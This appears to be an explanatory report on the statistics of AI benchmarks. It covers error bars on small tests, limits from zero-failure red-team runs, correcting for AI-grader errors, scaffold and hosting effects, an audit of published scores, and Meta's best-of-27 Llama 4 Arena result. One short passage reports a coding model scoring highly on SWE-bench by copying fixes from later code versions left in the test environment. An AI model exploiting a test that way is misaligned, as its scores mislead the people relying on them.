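The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that many current tests are too small for this approximation. Expert-written tasks are expensive, so specialised benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of them. Even a larger benchmark may report scores for small categories. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 very hard mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

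The failure is easiest to see when accuracy is near 100 percent. The table gives 95 percent intervals for a model that answers 19 or 20 out of 20 questions correctly.

| Method | 19 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85.4 to 104.6% | 100 to 100% |
| Wilson interval | 76.4 to 99.1% | 83.9 to 100% |
| Bayesian interval | 76.2 to 98.8% | 83.9 to 99.9% |

The normal approximation gives impossible accuracies above 100 percent in the first case and complete certainty in the second. The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this by including the true accuracies that are compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each of those accuracies would produce. The Bayesian method starts with all accuracies from 0 to 100 percent equally likely and then updates on the results. A third alternative, the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses exact probabilities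 but tends to be wider than necessary.

Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods on simulated tests, where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well at every test size. When questions came in groups, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every test size.

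They accept that the normal approximation works for large tests. For the score of 80 percent on 198 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 73.9 to 85.0 percent, almost the same as the earlier one. They still argue for switching because nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and the alternatives are nearly as easy to calculate and no worse on large tests. A common complaint about Bayesian methods is that the starting assumption affects the answer. To test this, they simulated models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, which didn't fit the assumption of equal likelihood. The Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

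### No failures in 300 trials

Safety tests often produce a score of 0% or 100% because the model never does the harmful thing during the test. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails.

A better limit is the highest failure rate at which a model would still have a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, it passes 300 independent trials with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when p is about 0.0099, so with 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is below roughly 1 percent. A failure rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the limit. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such limits back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to a 1983 paper by Hanley and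 Lippman-Hand, which brought them to medicine.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, can show that a model's failure rate is below 0.57 percent. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59 percent chance of passing all 520. Ruling out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 requests, and ruling out a rate a tenth as high takes about 30,000. Kaur argues that clean results are good evidence about common failures but nearly useless for rare catastrophic ones, where developers should rely on other evidence.

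All these limits assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If requests come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 300 requests give only as much information as about 160 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 percent to nearly 2. In Kaur's view, an expert who tries a hundred approaches in one session, building each on the last, has run one trial.

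The limit also depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. Kaur could therefore calculate a range for the share of prompts that led to a bad response, 0.33 to 3.09 percent, but not for the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

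Above all, the limit applies only to situations like those in the test. A model could pass every English prompt and fail most Portuguese ones, and more English trials would not reveal this. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark were about three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Most users aren't attackers, so the prompts may still be a good sample of attacks, but Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

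Medical researchers face the same problem with drugs that seem to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug studies, recommends asking how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Kaur proposes measuring thoroughness in AI testing by running the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. Acceptable models then survive it nine times as often as unsafe ones, so survival is strong evidence of safety. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, they survive it only one and a half times as often, and survival is weak evidence.

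### When the grader makes mistakes

So far, the calculations have assumed that someone knows which answers are right. When a language model does the grading, the reported score also includes the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts 95 percent of right answers and rejects 75 percent of wrong ones, so that it accepts the other 25 percent by mistake. If the true accuracy is θ, the share it accepts is

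0.95θ + 0.25(1 − θ) = 0.25 + 0.70θ

If the grader reports 70 percent, then θ = (0.70 − 0.25)/0.70, or about 64 percent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 643 are right, of which the grader accepts 611. It also accepts 89 of the 357 wrong ones, which brings the total to 700. In general,

true accuracy = (reported score + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of right answers the grader accepts and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI graders.

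This grader overstates true accuracies below 83 percent and understates those above, because a very accurate model has few wrong answers that the grader could mistakenly accept and many right ones that it could mistakenly reject. The grader also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of ten points is measured as seven.

People have to grade a sample of answers themselves to measure the grader's error rates, and that sample adds uncertainty. Suppose the score of 70 percent comes from 1,000 answers, and people have checked the grader on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The uncorrected interval runs from about 67 to 73 percent and does not include the corrected estimate of 64 percent. With the method of Lee and colleagues, the interval runs from about 57 to 72 percent. Grading a million more answers automatically would narrow this interval only slightly, because most of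 the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human checks.

Lee and colleagues tried the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. It reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials. But none of the seven AI graders they tested on this data was accurate enough to do better than spending the same human effort on grading test answers directly, without AI. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, an AI grader did do better than human grading alone.

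The correction can also make a comparison less accurate, because a grader may accept one model's wrong answers more often than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but one AI grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

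The formula failed so badly because this grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. The correction divides by that sum minus 1, so when the sum is close to 1, small errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity become large errors in the corrected score.

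A different method starts from human grades of each model's own answers and uses the AI grades only to refine them. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Better graders would make such failures rarer, but testers still have to check the grader separately on each model before using the same correction for both.

Grader error also weakens safety results that show no failures. If human checks show that a grader catches only a fifth of failures, then after 300 trials with none flagged, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 5 percent instead of 1. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, found an AI grader that caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. It concludes that when such a grader reports no failures, nobody can put any limit on the true rate without independent human labels.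 The hospital summaries from Pieces Technologies also lacked this independent check, since physicians saw only the errors that a second AI had flagged.

### What an error bar leaves out

Published error bars are often too short even for the errors they are meant to cover. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. A 95 percent interval half as wide as it should be would contain the true value only about 67 percent of the time.

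A correct standard error doesn't account for bias. If a model's true accuracy is 78 percent, but a tenth of the test questions have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right, it will score about 80 percent. With 198 questions, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 78 percent. With 5,000 questions and the same share of leaks, the interval runs from about 79 to 81 percent, which excludes the true accuracy.

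The interval also leaves out the effects of choices the tester never varied, such as the prompt, the tools and the answer format. It doesn't account for a developer testing many versions of a model and publishing the best score, either. These factors can affect a score far more than sampling error does, as happened when researchers removed the answer options from medical exam questions.

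## One model, different scores from different testers

Three organisations have published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The lowest is 84.7 percent, from the leaderboard site LLM Stats, and the highest is 98.9 percent, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The standard error on 500 questions is less than two points, so chance can't explain a gap of 14 points. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found the gap while auditing published test results, and think the testers probably used different set-ups (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026).

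A tester chooses the prompt, the temperature, the scaffold and often the company whose computers run the model. Epoch AI has measured how much these choices can change a score. Its experiments mostly used models from 2025, and no single model was used in all of them.

### Prompts and answer formats

GPQA Diamond is simple to run because each item is a science question with four options. Even so, the four popular testing programs compared in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* all word the prompt differently. Their default temperatures range from 0 to 1, and only some include an instruction to think step by step.

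Epoch ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74 to 80 percent. The test had only 198 questions, so the differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. The six-point spread therefore isn't evidence that the prompt mattered for this model.

Prompts mattered more for older models, partly because the prompt specifies the answer format that the grading program looks for. Epoch AI found that two older models, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged 15 percent on GPQA Diamond, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. They often failed to write "Answer:" followed by a letter, and they received no credit for those questions.

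### Scaffolds

The scaffold has a much larger effect on tests of agents. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has stopped reporting because of flaws in its tasks, consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model has to find and fix the faulty code, and then a program runs the project's tests. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model.

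Gaps that large are unlikely to be noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains several ways a scaffold can help or hurt. The scaffold SWE-Agent shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors, which works better than standard commands. Others have the model write several solutions and select one, which costs more. Developers also train their models to work with particular tools. With unfamiliar tools, some models can't issue a valid command, so they fail tasks they might otherwise have solved. DeepSeek reported 57.6 percent for its R1-0528 model using a scaffold called Agentless, but Brand and Denain got 33 percent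 with their own tools.

In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now omits the older results from the default graph. Showing them alongside the new ones would have made the upgrade look like progress in AI.

Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter compared with models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that, on the public SWE-bench leaderboard, models entered with more than one scaffold had a median gap of 15.6 points between their best and worst scores. The median gap was 12.0 points for scaffolds entered with different models. These entries didn't come from a controlled experiment, so some of the scaffold effect may come from some teams working harder than others.

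*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared models and scaffolds across many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. Averaging across benchmarks can hide scaffold effects, because a scaffold that helps on one benchmark may hurt on another. The result also depends on which models the researchers include, since a mixture of weak and strong ones makes the choice of model look more important.

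There is some direct evidence that the effect depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds ranked the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.577). Changing the scaffold could also change which tasks a model solved without raising its overall score.

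### The computers that run the test

Even with the same model, scaffold and tasks, an agent's score can depend on how much memory and computing power it gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. The model scored six points higher with unlimited resources than with strict limits.

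Giving the model up to about three times the benchmark's recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score barely changed because the model would have failed most of the affected tasks anyway. Resources beyond that let the model use different methods. On one statistics task, some models began by installing many standard software packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. A tight memory limit therefore favours models that happen to use little memory, which may or may not be what the tester wants to measure.

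Anyone can download and host an open model, so its score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies and averaged four runs for each. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the figures from Epoch's chart for GLM-4.6, another Chinese open model, on 15 providers. It scored around 80 percent on the best and below 40 percent on the worst.

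Much of the variation in scores had little to do with the model's knowledge of science. Epoch AI found that some providers rejected requests when there were too many, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. One provider didn't receive the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A model that would answer 80 percent of questions correctly scores 40 percent if half its answers never arrive and are counted as wrong.

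Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, though it normally tries to resolve all errors before publishing a score. The spread therefore shows how far off a careless tester's scores can be, not how much careful testers usually disagree. It is still relevant to customers, who don't get an answer from a failed request either.

Scores for the same model still differed between providers in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared providers with its own reference copies of three open models, set up as the developers recommend. On a set of difficult reasoning questions, GLM-5.2 got half the reference score or less with the providers that had the tightest output limits. On a test of using software tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent with some providers and 37 percent on the reference copy. But most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference score.

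### Do developers inflate their scores?

Because the set-up can change a score so much, a developer could choose one that makes its model look better. To check for this, Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight companies.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
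| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch divided the difference by the standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been statistically significant, but none was larger than 1. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

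The test could only have detected fairly large exaggerations, of about 4 to 6 points depending on the model. A paired comparison could have detected smaller differences, because both scores came from the same questions, while Epoch's standard errors include chance variation in which questions were chosen. Excluding Mistral's score, which came from an outside tester, six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average across all seven was 1.1 points higher. That could easily be chance, or it could reflect a slight tendency to choose favourable settings.

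So the comparison doesn't show that developers systematically inflate their scores, at least on GPQA Diamond, but it can't rule out regular inflation of a point or two. It is also weak evidence about agent tests, where developers have far more choices to make. DeepSeek's figure for R1 on GPQA Diamond was within 0.2 points of Epoch's, but its figure for an updated R1 on SWE-bench Verified was almost 25 points higher than Brand and Denain's. That gap is more likely due to the scaffold than to dishonesty.

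Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65 percent for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55 percent over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but can't tell which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature.

### An audit of published scores

Reuel and colleagues measured how common such omissions are. As of June 2026, their database held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It draws on testing programs, leaderboards and volunteers' contributions. Software sorts the results by model, benchmark and metric (the rule for calculating the score).

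| What they measured | How they computed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | Share of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric with no recorded temperature or no recorded limit on output length. Agent tests also need the scaffold, the evaluation plan and its limits. | 96.5% |
| Only one source | Share of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark that only one party reported | 98.2% |
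| Disagreement | Share of 181 groups of scores, each for one model and metric from several organisations, that differ by more than 5 percent of the metric's scale | 51.9% |

GPT-5 is typical. The database has 213 results for it from 19 organisations, and 95 percent of those results lack a temperature or an output limit. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records for these pairs contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

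Reuel and colleagues also report that sources diverged on at least one metric in only 7.2 percent of the pairs with several sources. But there are about 900 such pairs and only 181 groups of scores to compare, so for most pairs the sources apparently had no metric in common. The 52 percent figure is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores differ. We can't infer from it how often the other 98 percent of results would fail to match a second test, because testers don't choose at random which models to retest.

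The 5 percent threshold is also crude because it ignores the number of questions on a test. On a test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers would exceed it, even though rerunning the same model could easily produce that difference. On a test with 10,000 questions, a four-point gap would be far too large to attribute to chance, but the audit wouldn't flag it.

### What the software could miss

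A blank field means that a setting isn't in the database, but the tester may still have published it. If a developer gives the temperature in a footnote and the software doesn't collect it, the audit counts it as missing. The figure of zero for developers therefore probably understates how much they disclose. Google, for instance, has published a document on its test methods with each recent model.

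In another way, the audit is too lenient. A multiple-choice result passes if its record includes the temperature and output limit, even if it omits the prompt and hosting provider. Some of the 3.5 percent that passed may therefore be impossible to reproduce.

The software also has to recognise that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model. The researchers checked samples of 200 names of each kind and found that it correctly identified 98.3 percent of models, 86.7 percent of metrics and 77.4 percent of benchmarks. If these errors were independent, it would get all three right about two-thirds of the time, though it may do better on common names. Merging two different benchmarks can create a false disagreement, and splitting one benchmark in two can hide that several organisations tested the same thing.

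One of the paper's examples may be a false alarm of this kind. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9 percent for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 percent. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so these could be correct scores for two different models.

The audit's measure of benchmark documentation needs similar caution. The median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the information the researchers looked for, or three of 28 fields. This mostly reflects how many benchmarks didn't yet have a description generated by another AI tool, which supplies much of that information. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description averaged 93 percent and the rest 11 percent.

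### A record behind each score

The researchers' remedy is the Evaluation Card, an online record that links a score to the exact test, the known settings and the source. It replaces a label such as "MATH" with a path of up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, any composite index that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the subset of questions, and the metric. Readers can then see whether two scores with the same label come from the same questions and scoring rule.

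In one record, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84.3 percent on GPQA Diamond. The record lists the company that ran the test (Writer), the testing program and version, the copy of the questions used, and the software that ran the model. It also keeps the original spelling of each name, so a reader can check whether the matching software identified it correctly.

Each card shows which settings are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other results disagree. Specialists can see the individual fields, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" when the prompt is missing. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use or produce evaluations, and the policy specialists among them said they had little time to work through technical details.

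The cards don't include grades, because a complete record can describe a bad test. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may still present completeness as proof of quality. A card shows GPT-5's conflicting MATH-500 scores side by side, but readers can find the cause only if the testers published how they ran the test.

### When a different set-up is fair

A special set-up for a model can be good elicitation or an unfair advantage, depending on what the tester claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that testers use the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably assemble when they want to show what a model can do. To show that one model is better than another, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared scaffold or a standard set of scaffolds chosen beforehand.

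By this rule, both SWE-bench scores for DeepSeek's R1-0528 are legitimate. The model could reach 57.6 percent with a scaffold that suited it, and it scored 33 percent with Epoch's tools. But comparing the higher figure with a rival's score from Epoch's tools would be misleading. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. The difference is more than twice the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as a meaningful advance.

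In tests of dangerous capabilities, a weak standard set-up can mislead. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A score obtained under such a limit is only a lower bound on what an attacker with more money could achieve.

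A shared scaffold can also favor some models. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex as one option, but its models have probably been trained with Codex more than rival models have. Testing every model with several scaffolds, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends, would show whether a model's lead depends on one of them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's post on the problems with SWE-bench Verified, proposes that outside auditors run both the company's preferred set-up and a standard one, and publish both scores.

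The essay also lists changes that developers made to their own tests between releases, some of which matter more than others. Anthropic averaged some models' SWE-bench scores over five runs and another's over 25, which affects the precision of a score but doesn't push it up or down. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks, which is also unlikely to matter much. When Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's score without 16 tasks that didn't run reliably on its system, the score fell from 59.9 to 59.8 percent.

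Other changes affect what the score measures. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI had o1 answer each question 64 times and scored the most common answer. It used eight answers for o3, and for GPT-5 it apparently dropped the voting and added tools. Someone who asks a model a question once shouldn't expect the accuracy of a 64-answer vote, though the vote is a fair test of what the model can do for a user willing to pay for that many answers.

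Some set-ups raise a score in ways that benefit no user. The Decoder reports that a small coding model, IQuest-Coder, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because the test environment accidentally included later versions of the code. The model looked up the fixes there instead of working them out. A programmer with a new bug has no future version to copy from, so the score was wrong under any interpretation.

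## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: reporting the best of many variants

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download (*The Llama 4 herd*, 2025). Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. That score put it in second place. The downloadable model was a different version, and it ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it a week later.

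Researchers then found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Meta could see each variant's score before deciding which to publish, and a score chosen that way tends to be too high even if nobody alters any votes.

### How votes become ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a 2026 study of Arena votes, describes how Chatbot Arena works. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, which the site picks and labels A and B. The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. A model's reputation therefore can't influence the vote, and there is no answer key to leak. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment now depended partly on the site's rankings.

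A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives each model a rating R such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of their contests, and one rated 400 points above should win 91 percent. Two models can be compared without meeting, because shared opponents link their ratings. Only differences between ratings matter, and they measure which answers voters prefer, not which are correct.

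### The version Meta submitted

The Arena listed Meta's entry as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules didn't forbid customised models, but nothing on the Arena indicated that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this version was optimised for chat.

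The operators, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the votes with the prompts and answers. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version's published answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules.

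That version was still a decent model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page places it 15th of the 101 models then in the organisation's index, which doesn't use Arena votes. That rank and its 32nd place on the Arena are both well below second, but they aren't directly comparable because the two rankings cover different models.

### How researchers counted the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the site.

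The Arena's public data leave out private tests. To find them, the researchers ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. The Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the rankings. On the main leaderboard, they found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

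Models can be wrong about who made them. Some of the Arena's own experimental systems said they were ChatGPT, and four of the 27 variants were attributed to Meta based on one or two replies. The Logic notes that Cohere's research lab corrected the figures for Google after publication. But most of the Meta variants repeatedly identified themselves as Meta's, and the Arena's operators didn't dispute the count in their published reply. It is less clear how many of the 27 were candidates for the same public entry.

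### What choosing the highest score adds

Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, with a true rating of 1400. Each measured rating will be a little too high or too low, depending on who happened to vote. Singh and colleagues calculate that a rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of 6.3 points.

A single variant has a 2.3 percent chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. With 27 independent variants, the chance that at least one does so is 46 percent. On average, the highest score would be 2.0 standard errors above the true value, or about 1413.

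| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

These values are exact if the errors follow a bell curve. Singh and colleagues approximate them with √(2 ln N) for N variants, which gives somewhat higher figures, such as 2.6 standard errors for 27 variants.

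A normal error bar doesn't correct the excess. A 95 percent interval assumes that someone chose the model before seeing its score, so that its error was as likely to be negative as positive. The winner of 27 tests won partly because its error was positive. Its interval would run from about 1401 to 1425, just above the true rating of 1400. Over many such contests, the winner's interval would contain its true rating only about half the time. Collecting four times as many votes on every variant would halve both the excess and the width of the interval, so the interval would still miss the true rating about half the time.

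A fresh test corrects the excess. If 3,000 new people vote on the chosen variant, the error in the new rating is as likely to be negative as positive, because their votes played no part in choosing the variant. The new rating will average 1400, and its error bar will cover the true rating as often as it should. But the new result has to replace the old one. If the operators pool 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the excess remains, or about 8 points.

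Singh and colleagues tried this with a real model in March 2025. They submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had an error bar of about 20 points either way, so the gap could easily have arisen by chance. A developer who published only the higher score would still have gained four places without improving the model.

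### Luck and real differences between variants

Real variants usually differ in quality, so a developer that tests many can also find one that is truly better. Singh and colleagues simulated this case and found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. An earlier version of their chart showed a gain of about 100. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note defending the Arena, objected that the gain in the earlier chart depended entirely on how widely the researchers had assumed scores would vary. It also argued that finding a better variant isn't an error, because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help people select the best model.

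If the variants' true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an example, and each variant got 3,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 42 points above their average. Real differences would account for about 90 percent of the variation in scores, so about 38 of those points would be real and persist in a new test, while about 4 would be due to luck.

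The operators are therefore right that most of such a gain isn't statistical bias. The gain still gives the developer an advantage over one that submits a single model without knowing which of its candidates voters will like. A variant that is truly better on the Arena is better at winning votes, but it may not be better at anything else.

Luck can't explain most of what happened with Llama 4. In the test with identical copies, 17 points separated models four or five places apart, so the 13 points expected from choosing the best of 27 equal variants would hardly move a model from 32nd to second. Meta's experimental version probably did appeal more to voters, in which case more votes would only have confirmed its high rating. It was misleading to use that rating to promote the downloadable version, which was a different model, and only testing that version could reveal the problem.

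### Who gets the votes and prompts

Developers can also use the Arena to learn what its visitors ask. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the site sends that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7 percent combined. A company receives more prompts if it tests more variants or if the Arena shows its models more often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34 percent of the contests the researchers sampled, compared with 3.3 percent for a model from the start-up Reka. The operators say they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

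To test how much the data might help a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with an AI model as the judge. Against Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the Arena data did not make the model better in general.

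Cohere's models also received some prompts more than once. Of the prompts they received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January, so a developer who has one month's prompts already has some of the prompts its models will be tested on the next month.

ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with the Arena's, but human voters might not reward this kind of training as much as the AI judge did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can tune a model to Arena-style prompts, but weaker evidence of how much the model's public rating would rise.

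### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised some changes and disputed several claims. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. According to its *FAQ*, Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

| Criticism | Operators' reply | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can raise a score by 100 points | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it vanishes as new votes arrive | Mostly settled for luck. Singh and colleagues' own formula gives 18 points for 50 identical variants. |
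| Identical copies got different scores | Their error bars overlap | Settled. The gap was chance, which is why publishing only the better score misleads. |
| Open-source models get less than 9 percent of the data | Open models get 40.9 percent | Settled. The lower figure leaves out downloadable models with more restrictive licences. Adding them brings it to 38.6 percent. |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | Rules on unreleased models have been public since March 2024 | Partly settled. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants. |
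| Large companies got special treatment | Any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and Cohere tested nine | Unsettled. Cohere says it began private testing only for this study, and it's unclear how many smaller developers knew they could. |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112 percent | That experiment used ArenaHard and no human votes | Unsettled. The figure is the relative rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. |

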